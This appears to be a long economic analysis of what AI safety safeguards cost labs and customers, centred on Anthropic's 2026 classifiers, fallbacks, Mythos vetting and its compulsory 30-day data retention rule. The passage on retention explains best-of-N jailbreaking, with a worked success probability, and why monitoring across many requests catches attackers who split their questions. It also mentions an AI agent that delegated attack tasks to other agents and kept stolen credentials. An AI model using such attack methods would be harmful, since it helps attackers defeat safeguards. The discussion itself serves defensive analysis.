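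Safeguards create extra work for developers who use the API. Claude's own apps switch to Opus automatically, but API developers have to set up the switch themselves, or their program receives a refusal instead of an answer. They also have to test their product on both models and make sure they have enough capacity on the fallback model, because Anthropic returns the refusal if that model is overloaded. After a conversation falls back, the API usually keeps it on the weaker model for about an hour. This spares the customer repeated charges for blocked attempts, but unrelated questions in the same conversation also go to the weaker model.

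### Storing and reviewing data

Anthropic must store Fable's prompts and answers for 30 days, which takes little computing but creates a lot of work for customers with confidential data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that regulated companies would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material.

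Nobody has published what such a review costs, but the staff time can quickly cost more than the tokens. If lawyers and security staff spend 100 hours on it at $200 an hour, the review costs $20,000, the price of 2.5 billion input tokens on Fable 5.2. A bank that plans to spend millions on AI can afford that, but a small medical software firm that spends $2,000 a month can't easily justify it.

Companies that never bought Fable also face this work, because their software suppliers may start using it. Forrester advised its clients to treat any supplier that does as a higher risk, reassess it, and add explicit terms on AI and data to the contract.

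Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), Anthropic's system for monitoring logs that stay in the customer's own cloud account, replaces some of these costs with others. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data. A company that processes a billion tokens a day produces about 4 gigabytes of text a day, or 120 gigabytes in 30 days, which should cost around $3 a month to store at typical cloud prices. The tokens would cost thousands of dollars a day. Reading and moving the data costs extra, but the total is still likely to be small compared with the cost of the tokens.

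Staff are a bigger expense. Under EFS, alerts about possible misuse go to the customer, and by default no one at Anthropic reads them. Help Net Security points out that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock takes at least five employees once holidays are included, or $750,000 a year if each costs $150,000. Large banks already have security teams that watch for alerts day and night, so their extra cost is much smaller. A company without such a team could check alerts only during office hours, but it might then find a stolen password a day late. The number of analysts a company needs also depends on the number of false alarms, which Anthropic hasn't published.

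### Vetting customers

A lab can sell a dangerous capability only to people it has checked, instead of blocking it for everyone. Anthropic does this with Mythos, at the same price per token as Fable, so vetted customers don't pay extra for the checks. The lab covers the cost of processing applications and forgoes sales to anyone it hasn't approved yet. Applicants have to complete paperwork and wait for approval.

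Approval has been slow. Access to the Mythos models grew from roughly 50 partners in April 2026 to 150 in June, according to Forrester. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks. When it released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme but hadn't opened enrolment to scientists generally. Only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply through separate verification programmes. A drug company that wanted the best model for molecular design in June therefore spent at least the summer using a weaker model or a competitor's.

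A lab can also lose sales because it hasn't checked who its customers are. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By June 30 it had restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and it began restoring Fable 5 on July 1. Routine identity checks might have let it keep serving Americans, but they would have added a step for every customer before and after the order.

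### Which costs are falling

Engineering has sharply reduced some of these burdens. Anthropic's redesigned system made weapons screening about 29 times cheaper, and retraining removed most of the fallbacks on everyday biology questions. Others depend on contracts and laws. A better classifier doesn't change an export rule or shorten the notice a software firm owes its clients before a new supplier handles their data. Engineers can sometimes work around such an obligation, as Anthropic is attempting with EFS, but then the customer has to run part of the safeguard.

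| Overhead | Reported size | Who bears it | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for weapons classifiers | 23.7% of inference in 2025, about 1% in 2026 (Anthropic) | Lab, and customers if it raises prices | Down sharply |
| Harmless requests refused by weapons classifiers | 0.073% of queries with the older system, 0.050% with the new one (Anthropic) | Customers | Down by about a third |
| Monitoring Astra for misalignment | Significant, with no figure (OpenAI) | Lab | New |
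| Fable's fallbacks overall | Under 5% of sessions at launch (Anthropic) | Customers, and the lab through cheaper answers | Down, but no new total published |
| Fallbacks on biology questions | 85% fewer than at launch (Anthropic) | Patients, students, health workers | Down sharply |
| Fallbacks in professional biology | Most dual-use research, with no rate published | Biologists and drug companies | Little change without vetting |
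| Fallbacks in cybersecurity | About 60% fewer per coding session in Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Security teams and programmers | Down, with penetration testing still blocked |
| Legal work caused by 30-day storage | No figure | Customers with confidential data | Fixed by contract and law, partly avoidable with EFS |
| Storage and alert review under EFS | Storage probably a few dollars a month, staff potentially hundreds of thousands a year (rough estimates) | Customers | New |
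| Vetting for Mythos | At least 12 weeks' wait for most biologists in 2026 | Applicants, and the lab through lost sales | Easing slowly |

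## How can the tolerable overhead be calculated?

A classifier and a contract clause burden a lab in different ways, so comparing them requires a common unit. A convenient one is the share of gross profit the lab gives up, where gross profit means revenue minus the cost of running the model for customers. No lab has published all the inputs for this calculation, so some of the numbers below are assumptions, labelled as illustrative. Elasticities appear without minus signs.

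### Step 1: Turn extra computing into a price

Suppose a safeguard adds a share *k* to the computing needed for each request, and serving costs make up a share *s* of the price. To recover the cost, the lab has to raise its price by

$$t = k \times s$$

Anthropic's 2025 weapons classifiers added about 24% to serving costs. If serving costs are 40% of the price (an illustrative figure), the lab must raise its price by 0.24 × 0.40 = 9.6% to cover the addition. That would take Fable 5.2 from $8 to $8.77 per million input tokens. The newer classifiers add about 1%, which would require a rise of only 0.4%, or about 3 cents.

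A serving cost of 40% of revenue is probably too high an estimate for Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of its $16.28 billion revenue. At that share, Anthropic would have to raise prices by 3.6% to cover the 24% overhead and by 0.15% to cover the 1% overhead. The 40% case is still worth calculating because a lab with lower prices or less efficient models would have thinner margins.

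A much larger figure comes from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which reports that Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. But this includes spending on more than customers' requests, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. A classifier that checks what customers type doesn't make training a new model more expensive, so using the 58 cents would overstate *s*.

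Fixed costs, such as safety researchers' salaries and testing before a release, don't belong in this step either. They stay the same however many tokens the lab sells, so they don't change which price earns the most. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, does find that a model that cost 1% more to train sells for about 0.43% more, and concludes that labs pass on part of their training costs. But the estimate comes from only 18 models, and models that cost more to train tend to be better, so customers would pay more for them anyway. The finding therefore doesn't show that a lab could charge extra for a bigger safety team.

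### Step 2: Estimate how many customers leave

With constant-elasticity demand, the share of its volume that the lab keeps after a price rise is

$$\frac{Q_1}{Q_0} = (1+t)^{-\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the elasticity. Take the 9.6% price rise. At an elasticity of 1.11, Demirer and colleagues' estimate for hosts of open-weight models, the lab keeps 1.096 to the power of −1.11, or 90.3%, and so loses about 10% of its volume. At an elasticity of 3 it loses about 24%. The 3 is illustrative. It stands for customers who have had a year or two to test alternatives.

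The formula assumes that customers respond to the tenth 1% increase just as they did to the first, which is reasonable only for small changes.

### Step 3: Pass the cost on or absorb it

A lab doesn't have to raise its price. Before the safeguard, $1 of sales costs 40 cents to serve and leaves 60 cents of gross profit. The safeguard raises the cost to 49.6 cents. If the lab absorbs this, it keeps every customer but earns only 50.4 cents. If it charges $1.096 instead, it still earns 60 cents on each unit but sells fewer units. Both choices earn the same when the loss of volume is

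$$\text{break-even loss} = \frac{t}{t+m} = \frac{0.096}{0.096+0.504} = 16\%$$

where *m* is the margin that remains if the lab absorbs the cost.

At an elasticity of 1.11, the lab passes the cost on because it loses only 10% of its volume, less than the break-even loss of 16%. It then earns 54.2 cents, down from 60. At an elasticity of 3, passing the cost on would lose it 24% of its volume and leave it with 45.6 cents, so it does better to absorb the cost and earn 50.4 cents.

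When the lab passes a cost on, its profit per unit doesn't change, so its gross profit falls by the same percentage as its volume. When it absorbs the cost, its gross profit falls by the break-even percentage. This makes the options easy to compare:

| Extra computing | Serving cost, share of price | Price rise needed | Profit lost if passed on, elasticity 1.11 | Profit lost if passed on, elasticity 3 | Profit lost if absorbed |
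|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40% (illustrative) | 9.6% | 9.7% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| 24% | 15% (Anthropic) | 3.6% | 3.8% | 10.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 40% (illustrative) | 0.4% | 0.44% | 1.2% | 0.67% |
| 1% | 15% (Anthropic) | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.45% | 0.18% |

In every row, the lab passes the cost on at 1.11 and absorbs it at 3. But with Anthropic's actual costs, the choice at 1.11 hardly matters, since the lab loses 3.8% of its profit if it passes the cost on and 4.2% if it absorbs it. At a 1% overhead, the choice matters little in any case. Classifiers that used 1% more computing would have added about $24 million to Anthropic's costs if they had covered all its traffic in the first half of 2026. Classifiers that used 24% more would have added about $580 million, nearly as much as Anthropic's price cuts and discounts cost it in the third quarter.

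Real labs can also pass on part of a cost, or pass it on only to some customers. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, the economist Alex Smolin argues that cheap open-weight models attract the customers who value AI least, while those who value it most stay with premium models. A closed lab's best response is then to lower its prices for the customers in between. By that logic, Anthropic should pass the cost of a classifier on to Fable's customers and absorb it on Sonnet.

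A lab can also pass a cost on without raising any price. Token prices have been falling with new releases, so the lab can cut the next model's price by 17% instead of a possible 20%. Customers never see an increase, but they still compare the new price with what rivals charge.

### Step 4: Treat contract terms as lost sales

Because a retention clause bars some customers completely and barely affects the rest, an elasticity says little about it. The calculation needs two other numbers:

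$$\text{loss} = b \times \ell$$

Here *b* is the share of customers' spending that the term bars, and ℓ is the share of the barred spending that leaves the lab instead of moving to its older models. If the term bars 10% of spending and 40% of the barred spending leaves (both figures are illustrative), the lab loses 4% of its customers' spending.

This understates the damage when the older model is cheaper. If the other 60% of the barred spending moves to a model at half the price, as Opus is to Fable, the lab loses half of that revenue too, unless those customers use more tokens to make up for the weaker model. The total loss is then

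$$b \times [\ell + (1-\ell)(1-r)] = 0.10 \times [0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.50] = 7\%$$

where *r* is the older model's price divided by the newer one's. For a new model, part of this is revenue the lab never had, because some of these customers were already on Opus and simply didn't upgrade.

Even the simpler figure of 4% is about nine times what the lab loses by passing on a 1% computing overhead at an elasticity of 1.11. A contract term that drives away more than one dollar in 230 costs the lab more than a classifier with that overhead. Because screening is now so cheap, contract terms probably affect the lab's finances more than the classifiers' computing does.

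A few large customers can change *b* considerably. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five biggest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each. If a customer of that size took all its work elsewhere because its legal department rejected a new term, Anthropic would lose more than the 4% in the example. This could happen quickly because, as Kahn notes, many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

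The same formula applies to enforcement. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue over those nine months, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A banned customer can't switch to an older Claude model, so ℓ is close to 100%, and closing all these accounts would cost up to 7% of revenue. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because some of these customers would follow the rules after a warning and others would return under a different name.

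### Step 5: Compare one lab with all closed labs

If every closed lab takes on the same cost, customers can avoid it only by switching to an open-weight model or giving up on AI. The elasticity shrinks accordingly:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{together}} = \varepsilon_{\text{alone}} \times \text{share of lost volume that leaves the closed labs}$$

In the invented example, Anthropic raises the price of all its models by 10% and loses 8 million tokens. Of these, 3 million go to open-weight models or to no AI at all, so 3/8 of the lost volume leaves the closed labs. If the same share applied to the elasticity of 1.11, the closed labs would face an elasticity of about 0.42 when they raised prices together. With serving costs at 40% of the price, each lab would then lose 3.7% of its volume by passing on the 24% overhead, compared with 9.7% if it acted alone.

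Lisk's estimates suggest an even bigger difference. He doesn't report an elasticity for all closed models together, but his demand model implies one, equal to his price coefficient of 0.211 multiplied by the share of the market that closed models don't have. If half of all AI use lies outside the products he studied, as he assumes, closed models have about 39% of the market and the elasticity is 0.211 × 0.61, or about 0.13. That is a sixth of the 0.78 he found for a single product. Under his alternative assumption of a third, the elasticity is 0.11.

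Both figures depend heavily on what Lisk assumed about AI use outside his sample, and his data end before the surge in Chinese open-weight models in 2026. Still, the direction is hard to dispute. Demirer and colleagues likewise expect their own estimate to be much larger than the elasticity of the whole market, because it includes switching between sellers.

Contract terms work the same way. If every closed lab required the same retention clause, a customer who objected to it could no longer avoid it by changing labs.

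Competing companies generally can't agree on a price increase without breaking antitrust law, but a regulation that raises all their costs has much the same effect. Anthropic seems to distinguish between safety measures it can adopt alone and those its competitors must adopt too. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that it will accept embedded outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow frontier model development only if the whole industry does. Few customers would leave a lab over an evaluator in its offices, but many would if its models fell six months behind.

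### The largest overhead a lab can bear

The steps also work backwards. Suppose a lab is willing to give up a share *x* of its gross profit for a safeguard. The largest computing overhead it can bear is

$$k_{\max} = \frac{(1-x)^{-1/\varepsilon}-1}{s} \;\text{ if it passes the cost on,} \qquad k_{\max} = \frac{x(1-s)}{s} \;\text{ if it absorbs it}$$

and it can choose whichever is larger. With an illustrative limit of 5% of gross profit, the results are:

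| Who adopts the safeguard | Elasticity | Maximum extra computing, serving cost 40% of price | Maximum extra computing, serving cost 15% of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 1.11 | 12% | 32% |
| One lab | 3 | 7.5% | 28% |
| All closed labs | 0.42 | 33% | 87% |
| All closed labs | 1.1 | 12% | 31% |

Screening's 1% overhead is far below every limit in the table. A lab with Anthropic's margins could afford even the 24% overhead of 2025, but a lab that acts alone and has serving costs equal to 40% of its price could not. The 100% overhead in Leike's two-answer example exceeds every limit.

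For a lab that acts alone, the margin matters more than the elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 1.11 to 3 lowers the limit by less than 40%, because the lab can always absorb the cost. Raising the serving cost from 15% to 40% of the price lowers the limit by 60% or more. Price wars therefore reduce what a lab can spend on safety even if its customers are no quicker to leave.

For contract terms, the same 5% limit means that *b* × ℓ can't exceed 5%. If 40% of the barred spending leaves, a term can bar at most 12.5% of spending.

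### Do the inputs fit together?

The Lerner rule, a standard result in economics, offers a check on these inputs. If a company raises its price by 1%, it gains about 1% of its revenue from the customers who stay. It also loses ε% of its volume, and with it the profit margin on those sales. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

$$\frac{P-c}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

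where *P* is the price and *c* is the cost of serving one more unit. An elasticity of 1.11 implies a margin of 90%, and an elasticity of 3 implies 33%. Lisk's 0.78 implies a margin of 128%, which is impossible, since the cost of serving would have to be negative. An elasticity below 1 therefore can't describe a company that already charges the most profitable price.

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) puts Anthropic's margin at 85%, which matches the 15% serving cost in step 1. Under the Lerner rule, that margin fits an elasticity of 1.18, close to the earlier figure of 1.11.

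The match may well be a coincidence. The 1.11 figure applies to hosts of open-weight models, so those hosts should be the ones with 90% margins. That seems very unlikely when each host competes with a dozen others to sell the same model. Either the hosts charge much less than they could or, more likely, their customers are more sensitive to price in the long run than daily data show.

The 85% margin is also an average, while the rule uses the cost of serving one more token. If a lab has to rent expensive extra computers to serve its newest customers, it earns a lower margin on those customers. For example, if the marginal cost is 30% of the price, twice the average cost, the margin is 70% and the implied elasticity rises to 1.4.

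Labs may also be charging less than the most profitable price to grow, as Lisk suggested. Smolin reaches a similar conclusion in the TSE interview, where he says labs charge developers a flat price per token with no volume discounts. In his theory, pricing this way maximises the total value of the market rather than the seller's own profit. But Anthropic does offer volume discounts. Kahn reports that it has been moving large customers to multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and cheaper tokens, and in Smolin's theory, minimum-spend plans are one way to maximise profit. So this explanation seems weaker for Anthropic's biggest customers than for developers who pay list price.

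High margins may not last long enough to be good evidence of long-run demand. Du describes how OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early reasoning model, until DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 in early 2025. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. This doesn't necessarily follow, because o1 may have needed far more computing than R1, and DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss. Even so, a lab that set its prices based on demand in late 2024 would have badly misjudged its customers a few months later.

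The illustrative elasticity of 3 also conflicts with the rule, because with a serving cost of 40% of the price, it implies that the lab is charging too much. If the lab cut its price by 40%, it would sell 4.6 times as much and earn about 54% more gross profit. Such a lab should worry about its price before its safeguards, unless it lacks the computing capacity to serve 4.6 times the volume. Competing labs cut prices sharply in 2026, which is some evidence that they think the elasticity is above 1.11.

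None of this gives a precise long-run elasticity. A lab checking whether it can afford a safeguard for the next two years should probably test elasticities of 2 or 3 as well as 1.11. At an elasticity of 2, with serving costs at 40% of the price, passing the 24% overhead on to customers would cut gross profit by about 17%, and absorbing it would cut gross profit by 16%.

### When computing is scarce

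These steps all assume the lab can buy as much computing as it needs at the usual price. If it can't, every hour a chip spends on screening is an hour the lab could have sold. With 24% more computing per request, the same chips serve 1/1.24 as many tokens, or 19% fewer. The lab's costs stay the same, so it loses much more gross profit than it would if it could buy more computing.

Losing customers, on the other hand, matters much less. If others are waiting for capacity, the lab gives them the computing time that the departing customers used. The reverse is true of a lab with idle chips that it has already paid for. It can run extra screening on them for almost nothing, but when a customer leaves, it loses the revenue and saves no cost. With serving costs at 40% of the price and no price change (both illustrative), gross profit falls by:

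| Effect of the safeguard | Computing available at the usual price | No more computing available | Idle computing, already paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% more computing per request | 16% | 32% | 0% |
| Customers with 10% of volume leave | 10% | 0% | 17% |

There is good evidence that Anthropic was short of computing in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. That was about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. Cape Fear Advisors note that the company says it buys such capacity "during periods of high demand". *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan,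 2026) reports that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because of this cost.

Customers also noticed a shortage. The analyst Nick Patience reports a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of these companies had probably just used up a cheap subscription, which can happen even when the lab has spare chips. Claude's customers may also run more long coding jobs, which reach any limit sooner.

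But Anthropic can't have been completely sold out. It cut its prices during the autumn, and a lab turning away large numbers of customers would have little reason to charge less. Most likely, Anthropic could get more computing capacity, but at a premium. If short-term capacity costs, say, 50% more than usual, the 24% overhead reduces gross profit by 24%, halfway between the 16% and the 32% in the table.

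The shortage may not last. Sacra puts Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, and the company owes much of its cloud spending whether or not customers use the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors report that either side can end its SpaceX computing agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027, which gives Anthropic some flexibility. If demand still falls short of the new capacity, Anthropic could run much heavier screening than it does today, but a contract term that drives customers away would cost it more.

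## What happened when Anthropic made data retention compulsory?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the condition that it could store every prompt and answer for 30 days. Existing zero data retention (ZDR) agreements didn't cover the new models, and Forrester told its clients that they couldn't opt out. This is the best natural experiment available on safety overhead, because Anthropic changed the terms for only some customers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the change affected only organisations with ZDR, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic was already storing the conversations of consumers and of businesses that used its ordinary chat product.

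These organisations had to turn on storage before they could use Fable. On Anthropic's own platform, they could do this for a single workspace, the area where one team or project uses Claude, and keep ZDR in the rest. On Microsoft's cloud, they had to create a separate subscription. A bank could therefore let its programmers use Fable on harmless code and keep client records on Opus, but it had to make sure that no client records ended up in the Fable workspace.

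By default, Anthropic's employees could not read the stored text, and the company deleted it after 30 days. But if an automated system flagged a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could open it. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reported that Anthropic could also keep flagged content for up to two years.

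Even under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic already kept the results of its safety classifiers and could store prompts and answers to comply with the law or combat misuse. The June rule went further by covering all of a customer's text, whether or not anything looked wrong.

### Why Anthropic wanted to store the data

A classifier that sees one request at a time can stop a request that is dangerous by itself. It is much weaker against an attacker who sends a lot of them. One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker rewrites a forbidden prompt hundreds of times in the hope that one version gets through. If each version has a 1% chance (an invented figure), the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is

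$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

A system that tracks earlier attempts could suspend the account after 20 of them, when the attacker has had only an 18% chance of success. But this is a weak reason to store text, because a lab can count blocked attempts from its classifier results alone, and Anthropic kept those results even for ZDR customers.

Stored text matters more when no single request looks bad enough to block. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

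Some invented numbers show why adding up such questions helps. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is preparing an attack, and that attackers are three times as likely as other users to ask any one of these questions. After one question, the odds that the user is an attacker are still only 3 in 100,000, and blocking the user would be absurd. After twelve different questions, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 3^{12} \approx 5.3$$

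or about five to one that the user is an attacker. This assumes that the questions are independent, which they aren't, since a network engineer may have good reasons to ask all twelve. A real system would need more evidence, but it can't collect any if it forgets each request immediately.

A lab could keep a suspicion score for each request and delete the text. It would then have to decide in advance what to score, and no reviewer could check afterwards whether the user was an attacker or an engineer.

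Anthropic was also worried about criminals who use a customer's stolen login. Their requests may look normal until someone compares them with the customer's usual activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises an operation against roughly 50 organisations, described by Anthropic in September, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic cites "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over the preceding months but doesn't say how much of it the stored data exposed.

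### How companies reacted

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day, though it was already selling the model to its own Copilot and cloud customers. Fable 5 was missing from the list of models in the employees' internal version of GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, according to The Verge's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*. Reuters reported that Microsoft's legal teams were evaluating the new terms. Microsoft feared that employees might accidentally share customer data or corporate details, and that Anthropic, a competitor, could then see them when investigating a flagged conversation. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that the company pointed its staff to Microsoft alternatives.

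In September, The Information reported that several other large companies had restricted Fable. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* traces the issue to the June change. A Chinese summary by 李, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, describes what each company did:

| Company | What it restricted | What it used | Did it leave Anthropic? |
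|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Employees' use of Fable 5 | Older Claude models and its own alternatives | No |
| Nvidia | Fable for sensitive work | Fable for open-source software, its own Nemotron models for core tasks such as supply chain monitoring | No |
| Palantir | Sales of Fable through its platform | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with ZDR | It paused Fable, with no sign that it dropped other Claude models |
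| Booz Allen Hamilton | Fable for work involving proprietary cybersecurity software | Unknown | No sign of it |
| A large US utility | Tests of Fable for core power infrastructure | Anthropic's products in finance and human resources | No |
| Novo Nordisk | Proprietary data in Claude | Claude for public and general material | No |

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies, went furthest. It had already been negotiating for an irrevocable ZDR guarantee for every Claude model. After the Fable rule, it paused sales of the model and insisted on the guarantee. The pause probably cost Anthropic more than one company's purchases, because it removed Fable from a platform that many organisations use. Palantir also gives its customers a handbook on negotiating ZDR terms with AI suppliers.

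The utility also asked for an irrevocable guarantee, and gave up its infrastructure tests when Anthropic refused. Customers like these object to the 30 days of storage, but they also want to be sure that Anthropic, which has overridden its ZDR agreements once, can't do so again, and a temporary exemption can't give them that assurance.

Unlike most companies, Nvidia makes its own models and can run sensitive work on them without an outside lab monitoring it. Justin Boitano, its vice president for enterprise AI, said that zero data retention should be on by default.

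Novo Nordisk is weaker evidence, since its ban on proprietary data applies to Claude in general and may be older than the Fable rule. The same summary mentions Northrop Grumman, but that defence company has long run open-weight models on servers with no internet connection, so Anthropic's rule evidently didn't prompt the choice.

Anthropic also lost some publicity because of the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports this and adds that "many businesses" declined to use Fable, but gives no number.

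These cases can't show how common the objection was, because a company that quietly turned storage on wouldn't have made the news. They are better evidence of what happens to work that a contract term bars. Except at Palantir, there is little sign that this work went to a rival lab. Most of these companies kept Fable for less sensitive work or kept using other Claude models. Anthropic therefore lost upgrades and new projects, but probably little of its existing revenue.

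### The June withdrawal

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic suspended it for everyone, for a reason unrelated to data retention. It had to do so to comply with a June 12 government order on foreign nationals. 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击*, a Chinese summary of British press coverage, reports that the government had cited national security and that it approved Fable's return on July 1.

Nobody has published figures on what individual customers did during those 19 days. They had used the model for only three days, so few can have built much around it, and most probably went back to Opus 4.8 or had never stopped using it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which later won a lot of business, didn't come out until July 9.

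The available totals suggest that Anthropic lost some growth but few customers. 赵 reports that the suspension clearly slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June. But revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion in July, up 38% from $47 billion in May. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly in June, though that share is a crude measure for such a short interruption because a business that paid its subscription on June 10 counts for the whole month.

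Buyers may have learned from the suspension that a government can switch off a frontier model overnight. But analysts and investors quoted in the same coverage said this worry had faded by August, and that price and performance mattered more when customers chose a model.

### Who imposed the rule?

赵 also reports that Ramp's economist Kharazian said data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration had held back Fable's adoption. But Anthropic says it introduced the rule itself. In an August risk report, which Axios quotes, the company called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular".

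Anthropic is almost certainly right. It had the rule in place on June 9, three days before the government's order, and that order concerned who could use the models, not how long Anthropic kept users' prompts. A federal rule for models this capable would presumably have applied to OpenAI too, but OpenAI kept offering ZDR on its best models. Anthropic also softened the rule in September without mentioning any need for government permission.

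The most likely explanation is that someone confused the two events. Kharazian may have done so himself, or the mistake may have been introduced in the English article or the Chinese summary that relayed his remark. The difference matters because a government rule would have applied to every lab, whereas Anthropic acted alone and gave its competitors a selling point.

### The concessions

Anthropic wrote in the same risk report that the rule posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

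OpenAI didn't adopt the same policy. On August 19, the week after that report, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reaffirmed ZDR for eligible API customers and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which lets customers keep their data on infrastructure they control or have OpenAI store it under encryption keys they control. Software looks for suspicious patterns across requests and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the prompts or answers. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI still keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

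OpenAI's post supports Anthropic's reason for the rule. It acknowledges that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, and that OpenAI currently checks ZDR customers' interactions one at a time. So OpenAI was selling frontier models to these customers without a kind of monitoring it considered useful, and the customers preferred its terms.

A day later, the press reported that Anthropic planned to let companies hold the data themselves. According to Help Net Security, eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months on the design with Anthropic, so the work must have started well before August 19. OpenAI's offer may only have hastened the announcement. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle a dispute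 with large customers.

On September 1, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It says it developed the system with more than 100 customers, and that its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank on the list of global systemically important banks. EFS wasn't ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR in the meantime. This exemption covers a company's internal applications, and Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw it.

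The different arrangements compare as follows:

| | June rule | EFS | Temporary ZDR | OpenAI's PSP, as previewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account | Nobody, once the model has answered | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Automated checks across many requests | Yes | Yes | No checks on stored text | Yes |
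| Who receives the alerts | Anthropic | The customer | Nobody | OpenAI, as a label without content |
| Whether the lab's staff can read flagged text | Yes, a few approved reviewers | No | No | No, apart from the legal exception |

### What customers can get now

EFS entered public beta in late November, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. Pogorelec reports that it works on Anthropic's own platform, the version of that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. It was not yet available on Microsoft's Foundry. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in the provider's environment.

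The June rule of 30-day retention still applies by default, but eligible organisations can ask for EFS and store the data themselves. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that companies could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. Anthropic's help page still listed 30-day retention as the default a day later. Eligible organisations can also use the temporary ZDR exemption while they move to EFS. A company that can't accept any of these options can use Opus with its old ZDR terms.

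EFS doesn't restore the old zero retention. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, notes that companies must still keep a copy, wherever it is stored. That copy can leak, and a court may be able to demand it. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never had their data. Neither lab has addressed whether a court hearing a suit against the lab could demand logs stored in a customer's account.

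Custody may still matter most to a bank. Banks already store large amounts of confidential data and have staff cleared to read it. In a testimonial in Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo says EFS gave it "exactly what we asked for": logs in its own environment, under its own keys.

### What monitoring Anthropic gave up

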